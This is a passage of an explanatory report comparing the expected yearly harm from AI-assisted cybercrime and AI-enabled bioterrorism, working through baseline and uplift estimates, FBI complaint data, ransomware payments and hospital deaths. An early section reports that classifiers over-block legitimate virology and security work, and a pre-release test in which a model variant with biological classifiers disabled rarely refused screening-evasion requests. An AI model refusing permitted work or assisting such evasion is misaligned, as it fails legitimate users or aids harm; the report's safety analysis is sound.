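# Comparing the expected harm of cybercrime and of AI-enabled biological catastrophe

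## What is being compared, and why the totals alone mislead

An AI model that can write software and explain laboratory methods can also help people who want to do harm. Some are cybercriminals, who commit fraud, theft and extortion through computers every day and cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Others might be terrorists who want to make a virus and start an epidemic. No terrorist has yet done that, with or without AI, but one who succeeded could kill millions of people. Comparing the expected harm means estimating how much damage AI is likely to add through cybercrime and through biological attacks, given how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how bad they are.

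AI developers guard against both dangers with much the same safeguards. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (automated checks that block or redirect such requests), and reserve the least restricted versions for vetted customers. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own rules, and that it had strengthened its protections accordingly. OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abusers, and it offers trusted defenders a specialised model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

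The layers matter because any one of them can fail. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested a later OpenAI model before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

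These safeguards also block people with legitimate purposes. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that its classifiers send a large fraction of questions on virology, toxicology and drug design to a weaker model, and it advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable 5 or 5.1 for research. People doing routine security work should also expect frequent interruptions. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier so that it stops fewer harmless requests. Developers have to decide separately for each field how much legitimate work to block for how much added safety, which is why it matters which harm is larger. Some people would put the strictest safeguards on cyber misuse, because its losses are certain and recur every year, while others would put them on biology, because a single successful attack could do more harm than decades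 of fraud.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its damage, usually for one year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for danger levels that all AI companies could share, calculate it separately for each kind of attack and then add up the results:

expected harm per year = Σ (*N* × *P* × *D*)

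Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *D* is the average damage of a success, and Σ means "sum over all kinds of attack". Each factor can be broken down further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates *N* by multiplying the number of people who carry out a type of attack by the number of attempts each makes per year. *P* is usually a product too, because an attacker has to get through several steps in a row. If three steps have success chances of 50%, 50% and 40%, the whole attack has a 10% chance of success.

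As an invented example of the formula, suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $1 billion a year. Now suppose someone attempts a catastrophic attack once a decade on average, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $100 billion. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 billion, which is also $1 billion a year.

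The formula includes both frequency and severity, so it avoids the errors of counting only incidents, which would miss the catastrophe, and of considering only the worst case, which would miss the fraud. But although both average $1 billion a year, their costs vary very differently from year to year. Fraud succeeds about 1,000 times a year, and if the attempts are independent, chance changes that number by only a few dozen, so almost every year costs between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion. The catastrophic attack costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the remaining one.

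Because of that difference, past records are much more useful for estimating the fraud than the catastrophe. A researcher with ten years of records could estimate the fraud quite well. For the catastrophe, ten years of records would show no loss about nine times in ten, and the researcher would be tempted to estimate zero. If the one bad year fell within the decade, the estimate would be $10 billion a year, ten times too high. Estimates of rare attacks therefore have to rely on models and judgement, and they have much wider ranges.

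Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from rare, very large events. In the example, it makes up all of the catastrophic attack's expected harm and practically none of the fraud's. Because the formula is a plain average, it counts losing $100 billion at once the same as losing $1 billion a year for a century. Anyone who thinks the single loss is worse needs a further argument.

### Baseline harm, added harm and uplift

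Neither $1 billion figure shows how much harm AI adds. Measuring that requires calculating expected harm twice, once without the AI capability in question and once with it. The first result is the baseline harm, and the second minus the first is the added harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks, uses a closely related term, "marginal risk", for the risk a new tool creates compared with existing technologies.

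Uplift is how much an AI system raises the number, success or damage of attacks over what existing tools allow. An AI system may let criminals send more fraudulent messages (*N*), write more convincing ones (*P*) or find the most valuable files once inside a network (*D*). Because these factors multiply, modest increases compound. If criminals make 20% more attempts and each is 50% more likely to succeed, the harm is 1.8 times as large.

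Suppose that in the invented example AI raises the number of fraud attempts from 10,000 to 12,000 a year and lets more people try the catastrophic attack, so that an attempt comes every two years instead of every ten. Fraud now costs $1.2 billion a year and the catastrophic attack an average of $5 billion a year. The baselines were identical, but AI has added $200 million a year to the harm from fraud and $4 billion to the harm from the catastrophic attack, twenty times as much. The ranking would reverse under other assumptions. For example, an AI system that only gives advice may do little for an attacker who cannot obtain materials or handle them in a laboratory. And if a step in the attack already succeeds half the time, help with that step alone can at most double the attack's overall chance of success.

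The right baseline depends on the question. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI, which suits a study of the effect of AI as a whole. A company about to release a new model faces the narrower question of what that model adds to the older ones attackers can already use. The new model may seem to add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI, but may add little compared with last year's models. Both answers can be correct, but a comparison of biology and cybercrime should use the same baseline for both.

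### A total set against an increase

The most common mistake in this field is to compare two yearly totals and conclude that cyber misuse is five times as large a problem as biological misuse. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 earlier estimates and puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts the biological risk from a certain level of AI capability at about $100 billion a year. The totals look comparable because both papers come from GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, and Righetti wrote or co-wrote both.

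The $500 billion is a total, whereas Righetti's $100 billion is an increase caused by AI. Most or all of the $500 billion would exist even if nobody had built a large AI model. Lukosiute and colleagues call it a baseline and leave the uplift from AI to later research. Righetti considers "lone wolf" attackers, who act individually or in groups of up to five. He asks what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody took further precautions. He equates the 12,000 extra deaths with roughly $100 billion, or a little over $8 million per death.

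The comparison gives a different result when it uses the same quantities for both risks. The table applies Righetti's rate per death to his other two figures. Its 20% increase in the cost of cybercrime due to AI is an assumption, because the true increase is unknown.

| Per year | Cybercrime | Lone-wolf epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capability | $500 billion | 2,000 deaths, about $17 billion |
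| With it | $600 billion | 14,000 deaths, about $117 billion |
| Increase | $100 billion | 12,000 deaths, about $100 billion |

Cybercrime's baseline harm is some thirty times larger than that of biological catastrophe, but the increases from AI are equal. That equality depends entirely on the 20% uplift for cybercrime, which Lukosiute and colleagues use as an example, not a measurement. Their method multiplies the baseline by the percentage uplift, so an uplift of 2% would add $10 billion, a tenth of the biological increase. The popular five-to-one ratio of cybercrime to biological harm would be right only if AI doubled cybercrime.

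All of these figures are uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, meaning they think there is a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range. A 20% uplift could therefore be anything from $20 billion to $200 billion. Righetti's interval for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The totals also cover different things, since the cyber total includes many kinds of online fraud and spending on defence, whereas the biological figure leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. The cyber baseline is also not entirely free of AI. Anterola and colleagues treat it as a world without AI, but part of it rests on a 2025 survey, and police had seen AI-assisted fraud by then.

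The opposite mistake is to compare the damage from one epidemic with a year of cybercrime losses. Righetti assumes that an epidemic, once under way, might kill 2.5 million people. At his dollar value per death, that comes to about $20 trillion, or 40 times the $500 billion for cybercrime. This comparison leaves out the probability that such an epidemic happens in a given year, and including that probability is most of the point of calculating expected harm. It also compares a single event with a yearly total made up of a great many small incidents. Even WannaCry, a notorious ransomware outbreak, cost $10 billion at the high end of the estimates that Lukosiute and colleagues cite.

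The increase in harm is the figure that matters for decisions about safeguards, because a safeguard on an AI model can prevent only the harm that the model would otherwise add. Even if a developer blocked every harmful cyber request, criminals would still have the stolen passwords, malicious programs and fraud scripts they had before, and the $500 billion would remain.

Defenders also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them, which complicates the comparison, mostly on the cyber side. Anterola and colleagues leave this out of their main calculation, so their estimate of added harm is gross, meaning that it counts attackers' gains without subtracting defenders' gains. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI could reduce cyber losses on balance. If it does, a safeguard that blocks defenders along with criminals could keep baseline losses from falling. But comparing net cyber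 harm with gross biological harm would also be lopsided, because it would subtract defenders' gains on only one side.

### The steps of a sound comparison

Murray and colleagues break the modelling of one AI risk into six steps: choose scenarios, split them into measurable factors, estimate the baseline without AI, pick indicators of what a model can do, use those indicators to estimate the uplift, and combine everything into an overall estimate with its uncertainty. Comparing two risks and acting on the comparison takes a few more steps.

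1. Estimate the baseline for each harm, and write down what it includes.
2. Estimate how far AI changes the attempts, the chance of success and the damage, then subtract the baseline.
3. Attach a range to every estimate. Where the evidence is mostly judgement, find out how other experts and forecasters judge the same question.
4. Check how much of each average comes from a few extreme outcomes.
5. Express both increases in one unit and over the same period.
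6. Work out how much of each increase a particular safeguard would prevent, and what useful work it would block.
7. Compare the results with the limits in laws and company rules, after checking whether a limit refers to a single incident or to a year's total.
8. Decide whether rare, extreme losses deserve more weight than their average gives them, and keep that judgement apart from the estimates.

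## How much cybercrime and ransomware cost each year

Cybercriminals have so many victims that researchers can estimate the baseline harm from complaints, surveys and payment records. But published estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Some of that spread comes from poor methods, but much of it comes from people using "cybercrime" for different crimes and "cost" for different losses.

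### Which crimes and which costs

Experts disagree on what counts as cybercrime. The US National Academies of Sciences separate crimes against computers and data, such as breaking into a network or locking its files, from older crimes that people now commit using technology, chiefly fraud. Many of the most expensive frauds involve no hacking, because the victim willingly sends money to someone posing as an investment adviser or a lover, so a total that covers only hacking omits them.

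Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, counting both hacking and fraud. They include fraud because police have already seen criminals use AI to commit it, and because hacks typically cost ordinary people money through fraud. Thieves who copy a company's customer records often sell them to fraudsters, who use them against the customers. An estimate that counted only the hack would include the company's repair bill but miss the customers' losses.

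The same paper sorts costs into four groups:

- Direct losses are money that passes from the victim to the criminal, through theft, trickery or a ransom.
- Response costs are what a victim spends afterwards on investigators, lawyers, fines and new equipment.
- Defence spending is what people and organisations pay to prevent attacks, including those who never suffer one.
- Indirect losses include sales that a company misses while its systems are down, damage to its reputation, stolen designs, and the deaths of patients whose hospital cannot treat them properly.

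Suppose a company pays a $1 million ransom, spends $2 million on repairs and loses $5 million in sales. The attack costs $1 million if only direct losses count, $3 million if repairs are included, and $8 million if lost sales are also included.

The $500 billion excludes indirect losses, which Lukosiute and colleagues left out because estimating them takes a lot of subjective judgement. After a case of industrial espionage, for example, a company may never learn what the thieves took, let alone what a rival gained. The figure also omits the distress of fraud victims and the suffering of people whom gangs hold captive and force to run scams. The United Nations estimates that there are about 120,000 such captives in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. On the other hand, the figure counts every stolen dollar as a cost, although some economists would call theft a transfer from victim to thief.

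### Totals in the trillions

The best-known large figure comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing firm. In August 2026, the firm's own Cybercrime Magazine repeated the estimate that cybercrime was on track to cost $10.5 trillion in 2025 and would reach $12.2 trillion by 2031 (*Cybersecurity Ventures and World Economic Forum On The Global Cost of Cybercrime*, 2026). The firm calculated the 2025 figure by taking an earlier figure and raising it by a fixed percentage every year. Any error in the starting figure therefore carries through to the 2025 estimate, and the firm has not published a method that would let anyone check the starting figure.

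There are good reasons to doubt the result. It amounts to about a tenth of world GDP, or nearly $1,300 per person. The projection for 2031 implies growth of only 2.5% a year, but the losses Americans reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025. A wide definition of indirect losses might account for part of the total, but without a method nobody can tell how much. Lukosiute and colleagues add that companies selling security products have a reason to publish high damage figures, because they gain publicity from them.

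The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published even larger estimates in 2018, and it did explain its methods. It built three economic models, which Lukosiute and colleagues examine in detail.

The first estimates what fraction of each economic sector's assets and income an attacker could reach, and what fraction of that an attack would destroy or steal. It then adds the knock-on losses in other sectors. Both fractions come from an analysis of about 50 Dutch companies. The result is $799 billion, of which $275 billion is direct cost.

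In its second model, RAND kept the Dutch figures for how much an attack would destroy, but used the financial filings of 4,447 listed companies to estimate their assets and counted all of those assets as exposed. RAND acknowledged that this would include assets such as a cornfield. This method raises the total to $10.1 trillion.

For the third model, RAND took about 900 incidents from a commercial database covering 2005 to 2015 and calculated the share of revenue each victim lost. It then applied those shares to the output of whole sectors, as though every company had suffered an incident of that kind. Because the database contains mostly incidents serious enough to attract attention, the shares are far above normal. This model gives $22.5 trillion, more than a fifth of the world economy.

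None of the three models measures expected harm. In the formula *N* × *P* × *D*, the first two estimate only the damage *D*, not how often attacks happen or succeed. The third in effect assumes that a serious attack hits everyone. The results might help an insurer estimate how much value is at risk. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that RAND did not set out to measure actual losses. People who quote the $10.1 trillion or the $22.5 trillion as a yearly cost are misreading the study.

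### Scaling up complaints to the FBI

The losses that victims report are a more solid starting point. In the United States, victims can file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 and losses of $20.877 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024.

Fraud makes up 85% of those losses. Victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments, $3 billion to criminals who broke into or imitated business email accounts and redirected payments, and $2.1 billion to people posing as technical support. The most common complaint was phishing, in which criminals send messages that look legitimate to obtain passwords or payment details. It accounted for 191,561 complaints but only 1% of the losses.

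To get from the 2024 figure to a world total, Lukosiute and colleagues make two adjustments. A former head of IC3 said that only 10–12% of American victims complained in 2016, so they multiply by 10. The world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, so they multiply again by 3.8:

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = $631 billion

If victims reported 90% of their losses, the total would be $70 billion. The same calculation with the FBI's 2025 figure gives $88 billion, or $793 billion if victims reported 10%.

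The estimate depends mostly on the reporting rate, and the multiplier of 10 is probably too high. The 10–12% figure is the share of victims who report, but the calculation needs the share of losses that are reported. Someone who has lost their savings has more reason to file a complaint than someone who paid $50 for shoes that never arrived. The FBI's data fit that explanation. About 256,000 of the nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024 involved a loss, and those losses averaged about $65,000. In the survey of American adults that Lukosiute and colleagues use for their estimate, the average loss ranged from $117 for goods that never arrived to about $3,500 for bank and card fraud. The two sources do not cover the same crimes, and the FBI's data include businesses, but the gap is very large.

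The Consumer Federation of America also scales up the FBI's data. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the reported amount, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Multiplying that by 3.8 would give a world total of $563 billion. A factor of seven corresponds to a reporting rate of 14%, the same as the UK National Crime Agency's estimate for fraud. But the agency's figure may have the same flaw if it also counts victims rather than money.

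Complaints are also an imperfect measure of cost because they mostly cover direct losses, and victims later recover some of the money. In certain cases of email fraud within the United States, the FBI's recovery team freezes or retrieves about 70% of the funds. Multiplying American losses by 3.8 to estimate world losses is crude, because it assumes that criminals take the same share of every country's income. It also counts some foreign losses twice, because about 15% of complaints in 2024 gave a foreign address.

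Complaints are even less reliable as a guide to trends. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Part of that fivefold rise must be real, but part may come from more victims knowing where to complain. Multiplying reported losses by 38 every year treats the whole rise as an increase in losses from crime, from $160 billion to $793 billion.

### What scammers earn

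Researchers can also estimate victims' losses from criminals' takings, since the two should be roughly equal. For online fraud, the best evidence of takings comes from people who escaped scam compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, and told journalists how much money their captors expected them to bring in.

The United States Institute of Peace estimated that the compounds take in $63.9 billion a year by multiplying the number of workers by $350 a day. Lukosiute and colleagues could not find a source for the $350, so they made two other estimates. The first uses the monthly quotas that workers reported, which ranged from $25,000 to $50,000. If 370,000 people each met the lower quota, the compounds would take in $111 billion a year, and if 500,000 people each met the higher one, they would take in $300 billion. Few workers can have brought in this much, since one who cleared $30,000 a month was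 among her boss's top earners. The second estimate uses ransoms and sale prices. A gang should be willing to release or sell a worker for about as much as that worker would earn it, so these prices imply yearly takings of between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues guess that the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion.

These figures are rough, but we can use them to check the FBI method. Americans reported $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and the FBI says that gangs in Southeast Asia run most of these scams. Scaling those losses to the world economy, without adding anything for unreported cases, gives $27 billion. If victims reported only a tenth of the money, the total would be $274 billion, more than twice the top of the range that Lukosiute and colleagues consider plausible for the compounds. This again suggests that a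 multiplier of 10 is too high, at least for this kind of fraud, but the check is not conclusive because an unknown number of scammers work elsewhere.

### Rebuilding the $500 billion estimate

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer victimisation surveys, which ask a random sample of people or firms about crimes they have suffered, including unreported ones. Their total is the sum of losses to businesses and other organisations, losses to individuals, and spending on cyber defence.

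#### Businesses

The business line starts from a 2025 survey of 2,180 British firms by the UK government. Of these, 43% had noticed a breach or an attack in the previous year. Among the firms attacked, 16% had suffered actual harm, such as stolen money or the loss of access to files, and the worst incident had cost them £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, harmed or not, that gives:

0.43 × 0.16 × £8,260 = £568, or about $726 per firm

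Getting from one average firm to the world takes four more steps. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply by 3, because firms gave the cost of only their worst incident; by 1.4 million, the number of British businesses with employees; by 1.8, to add government bodies such as hospitals; and by 32, the ratio of the world economy to the British one:

$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 = $176 billion

They round this up to $200 billion. The weakest step is the factor of 3, which is a guess. The survey's data on frequency imply that an average attacked firm faces about 20 attacks a year. If the worst attack did all the damage, the factor would be 1 and the figure would be $59 billion. If every attack did as much damage as the worst, the factor would be 20 and the figure would be $1.2 trillion. The researchers think the truth is probably closer to the lower end, since the worst attack is likely to account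 for a large part of a firm's losses.

The survey may also miss the largest losses. It classes any firm with 250 or more employees as large, and fewer than 80 such firms supplied data on costs. Some British companies have over 100,000 employees. If costs rise with size, the average could change a great deal depending on whether one of them was in the sample. The British government warns against extrapolating from the survey's cost data because the margins of error are wide.

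#### Individuals

For individuals, the paper uses Breen and colleagues' summer 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which covered six kinds of cybercrime. Multiplying the share of people who suffered each crime by the average loss gives the expected loss per adult.

| Crime | Share of adults affected | Average loss | Expected loss per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card fraud | 1.08% | $3,546 | $38.37 |
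| Advance payment for something that never comes | 0.28% | $1,659 | $4.65 |
| Goods paid for but not delivered | 3.2% | $117 | $3.74 |
| Goods delivered but not paid for | 0.34% | $419 | $1.44 |
| Extortion | 0.12% | $759 | $0.88 |
| Overpayment scams | 0.05% | $376 | $0.20 |

The total is about $49 per adult per year, and more than three-quarters of it comes from bank and card fraud. Most of the estimate therefore comes from the losses of roughly 108 people in a sample of 10,000. Victims tend to report what they lost at the time, and banks may have later reimbursed some of them.

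Lukosiute and colleagues adjust the $49 for inflation (× 1.25), then multiply by 267 million American adults and by 3.8 to extend the estimate to the rest of the world. That gives $62 billion for the six crimes. But the survey left out other crimes, including the investment scams that now dominate the FBI's figures, so they divide the $62 billion by the six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals.

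The paper's table gives that share as 14%, but the formula in the same table divides by 30%. The table reports a result of $240 billion, but dividing by 30% gives $207 billion and dividing by 14% gives $444 billion.

The text does not settle whether to use 30% or 14%. Breen and colleagues calculated the 30% from FBI complaints at the time of their survey. Lukosiute and colleagues say in one place that complaints for 2024 give a similar share, and in another that the share has fallen to 14%. They may have weighted crimes by the number of complaints in one case and by the money lost in the other, since they mention that weighting by money might be more accurate.

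For an estimate of dollars, weighting by money makes more sense than weighting by incidents. If the six crimes caused half of all incidents but only a tenth of all losses, doubling their cost would give only a fifth of the true total. Using the 30% share also in effect estimates the fraud of 2020 in 2024 prices, which leaves out the growth of cryptocurrency scams since then. The 14% share allows for that growth, provided the six surveyed crimes stayed at about their 2020 level, but it relies on complaints to the FBI. If victims of large investment scams complain more often than victims of card fraud, the six crimes make up more than 14% of true losses, and $444 billion is too high. The two results are better read as a range.

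#### Defence, and the total

The last line is spending on defence. Three market research firms put worldwide cybersecurity spending in 2024 at $154.6 billion, $193 billion and $244.4 billion, and Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a rough midpoint. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business line already includes, so they count only half, or $100 billion, though they have no data on the true split. The market figures measure security companies' revenue, so they leave out the salaries that firms pay their own security staff.

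The table below puts the three lines together, first as published and then recalculated without rounding up the business line.

| Billions of dollars per year | As published | Recalculated with 30% | Recalculated with 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and institutions | 200 | 176 | 176 |
| Individuals | 200 | 207 | 444 |
| Defence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 483 | 720 |

The published total of $500 billion therefore depends on the 30% figure. Using 14% instead would raise the central estimate to about $720 billion, still within the 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This affects the comparison with biology, because to add $100 billion a year, AI would have to raise a $500 billion baseline by 20% but a $720 billion baseline by only about 14%.

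The FBI's data don't show whether the 30% or the 14% share is more accurate. The 2024 complaints scale to $63 billion worldwide without any correction for unreported cases. With the 30% share, direct losses in the recalculated survey estimate are about $270 billion, which would mean that victims report 23% of the money they lose. With the 14% share, they are about $510 billion, which would mean that victims report 12%. The 12% rate is close to the share of victims who complain, but the 23% rate fits the evidence that people with large losses complain more often. For that reason, $500 billion remains a reasonable central figure, though the true cost could be further above it than the simple sum suggests.

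### Ransomware payments and the damage behind them

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. They usually demand cryptocurrency. Every transaction appears on a public ledger called a blockchain, which makes ransoms unusually easy to count. Tracing companies identify each gang's addresses and add up the payments they receive.

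One of these companies, Chainalysis, counted $820 million in ransom payments for 2025, 8% less than for 2024 (Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026)). Another, TRM Labs, found about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). Both companies can miss payments to addresses that nobody has yet linked to a gang, so initial totals tend to rise. Chainalysis raised its 2024 figure from $813 million to $892 million and expects its 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million.

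Ransomware payments have fallen since 2023, when Chainalysis counted $1.1 billion, even though the number of victims that gangs named on their websites rose by 50% in 2025. Some of those claims are false, since gangs repost old victims or copy names from one another. But security firms also report that fewer victims pay, partly because more of them keep good backups. Chainalysis estimates that only 28% of ransoms were paid in 2025, possibly the lowest share ever, while the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

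The FBI's figure for ransomware losses in 2025 is much lower still, at $32.3 million from 3,611 complaints. That is about 4% of the payments Chainalysis traced worldwide. The FBI says that some victims report no amount, others go directly to its field offices, and the figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside help. It is therefore not a sound estimate of what ransomware costs, even in the United States.

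Ransom payments are a poor measure of the damage from ransomware, because a victim that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems and operate without them in the meantime. The casino company MGM Resorts paid no ransom after an attack in 2023 but estimated its losses at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production lines in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) of economic damage, which Chainalysis calls the highest cost of any cyber incident in British history. That is three times the value of all the ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* classes the incident as a ransomware attack.

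The case also exposes a gap in the $500 billion estimate. Lukosiute and colleagues first estimate that all private British firms together lose about $3 billion a year, then scale up to the public sector and the world. This one attack cost nearly as much. Lost production probably accounts for much of the damage, and the paper mostly excludes such losses. Still, a telephone survey of about 2,000 firms would almost certainly miss an attack this large, and if one happens every few years, the true average yearly loss is noticeably higher than the survey shows.

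Journalists and analysts write about these two cases because they were so expensive, so their ratio of damage to ransom is a poor guide to other attacks. The average worst incident in the British survey, across all kinds of attack, cost £8,260. No source gives a reliable world total for damage from ransomware alone, and adding one to the $500 billion would double-count most of it, because the business line already includes it.

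### Deaths in attacked hospitals

Some ransomware attacks also kill people. When a hospital loses its computers, staff may have no access to medical histories, scans or test results, and ambulances may have to take patients elsewhere. It is hard to tell from individual cases whether these disruptions raise the death rate, because hospital patients die for many reasons.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, used insurance records from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to address the problem. An earlier manuscript by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes how they built a list of 374 ransomware attacks on health care providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these attacks, 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals.

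The number of patients at hospitals hit by ransomware fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). An attack may change which kinds of patients come to a hospital, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates before and after. The researchers therefore studied patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected their choice of hospital.

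They compared these patients with others who had entered the same hospital in the previous five weeks and left before the attack. Sicker people stay longer, so even without an attack, patients in a hospital on any given day are more likely to die than those who have already gone home. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison, for the same dates, at similar hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. They excluded hospitals in the same local area because those might have been taking in diverted patients. At the unaffected hospitals, the death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher among patients who were still there than among those who had left. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 1.2 points wider, and the researchers attribute only this extra difference to the attack.

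After Neprash and colleagues adjusted for age, illness and type of treatment, the effect was 1.27 percentage points, a 34% increase relative to the sample's average death rate of 3.74%. As a check, they repeated the analysis using hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group. The effect was then 1.40 points, a 38% increase relative to an average of 3.64%.

The design is strong for a question that nobody could study by experiment. Attacked hospitals were larger and less often rural than others, but nothing the researchers measured predicted the week of an attack. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The margin of error around the 1.27-point estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. When the researchers dropped two attacks that each hit many hospitals, the estimate fell slightly, to 1.15 points, and the range just included zero, though it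 still excluded zero with the second comparison group.

The study found no significant rise in deaths at nearby hospitals, which took in most of the patients that attacked hospitals lost. But for the nearest hospitals, the margin of error is wide enough to include an increase of nearly one percentage point.

A rough calculation converts the percentages into deaths. The attacked hospitals averaged about 3,300 Medicare admissions a year, or nine a day. If patients stay five days on average, about 46 are in each hospital when an attack begins, and an increase of 1.27 points means 0.6 extra deaths per hospital. Across 163 hospitals, that is roughly 95 deaths in six years, with a range of 30 to 160 from the statistical margin alone. The calculation excludes younger patients, people who died because an ambulance had to drive further, and hospitals outside the United States.

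## How much cyber harm AI could add

AI could add to the $500 billion baseline in two ways. Criminals could use it to commit more fraud, theft and extortion, or to make more money from each crime. Someone could also use it to launch an attack so large that a single incident costs as much as months of ordinary crime. An increase in ordinary crime would be hard to measure because it would be spread across millions of victims. Giant attacks are so rare that estimates of their probability rest mostly on judgement.

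### A small rise in ordinary crime

Lukosiute and colleagues calculate what a given AI-driven increase in cybercrime would cost, but do not estimate how large the increase is. On their baseline, an increase of 0.2% adds $1 billion a year, 2% adds $10 billion and 20% adds $100 billion. They think criminals could plausibly reach 20% just by carrying out existing crimes more efficiently. Because total harm is the product of the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success, a rise of only 6.3% in each would be enough.

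This arithmetic assumes that the whole $500 billion grows along with crime. About $100 billion of it is spending on defence, which does not automatically rise when criminals become more effective. If only the other $400 billion grows, a 20% uplift adds $80 billion, and adding $100 billion takes a 25% uplift. If AI helped only with crimes against individuals, which cost about $200 billion, it would have to raise those losses by half to add $100 billion. But companies worried about AI might spend more on defence, which would be an added cost.

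### Why loss figures would not reveal it

Existing data could not show a 20% increase, let alone a 2% increase. The 90% interval for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the true cost could double and still fall within that range. Lukosiute and colleagues add that victims fail to report many crimes, that definitions change over time and that countries measure losses differently.

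Repeating the same survey every year would avoid some of these problems, but the samples are too small to detect a small rise. In the 2020 survey of American adults behind the estimate for individuals, about 108 people out of 10,000 had lost money to bank or card fraud. If researchers repeated that survey and nothing had changed, the number of victims could still differ by as much as 27% by chance. Detecting a 2% rise in victims would take about 1.8 million respondents per survey. Detecting the same rise in total losses would take even more, because the amounts victims lose vary so much.

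Criminals had better AI tools in 2025 than in 2024. Between those years, the losses Americans reported to the FBI rose by 26%, while traced ransomware payments worldwide fell by 8%. These figures, published in 2026, don't separate the effect of AI from other causes, so it is difficult to tell from them how much harm AI added.

Some attackers use AI. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a 2025 case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which an attacker had Claude pick out the most valuable information in a victim's data. But adding up the losses from AI-assisted crimes would not show how much harm AI added, because a fraudster who writes messages with AI might have cheated the same person without it. The total would also miss many cases, since victims often cannot tell whether AI was used.

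As an alternative, the same researchers propose tracking signs that criminals are adopting AI. They would choose crimes that represent the main sources of damage, then check each for traces of AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would regularly review the evidence and judge whether AI had raised the damage from a type of crime by, say, 20%.

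This would probably give earlier warning than loss totals, but the signs can be ambiguous. If AI becomes cheaper than the captive workers in scam compounds, gangs may want fewer of them, but they may want more if AI makes each worker more productive. Fraud could rise in either case. The panel would still have to use its judgement to estimate damage from evidence of adoption.

### Modelling attacks step by step

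Researchers can also model particular kinds of attack and ask which parts AI makes easier. A team led by SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, did this for nine scenarios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers phishing by amateurs, data theft, the theft of log-ins for resale, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by the most capable states.

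Each model applies the formula for expected harm to one scenario. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue. They assume that an attacker must complete every step in the scenario:

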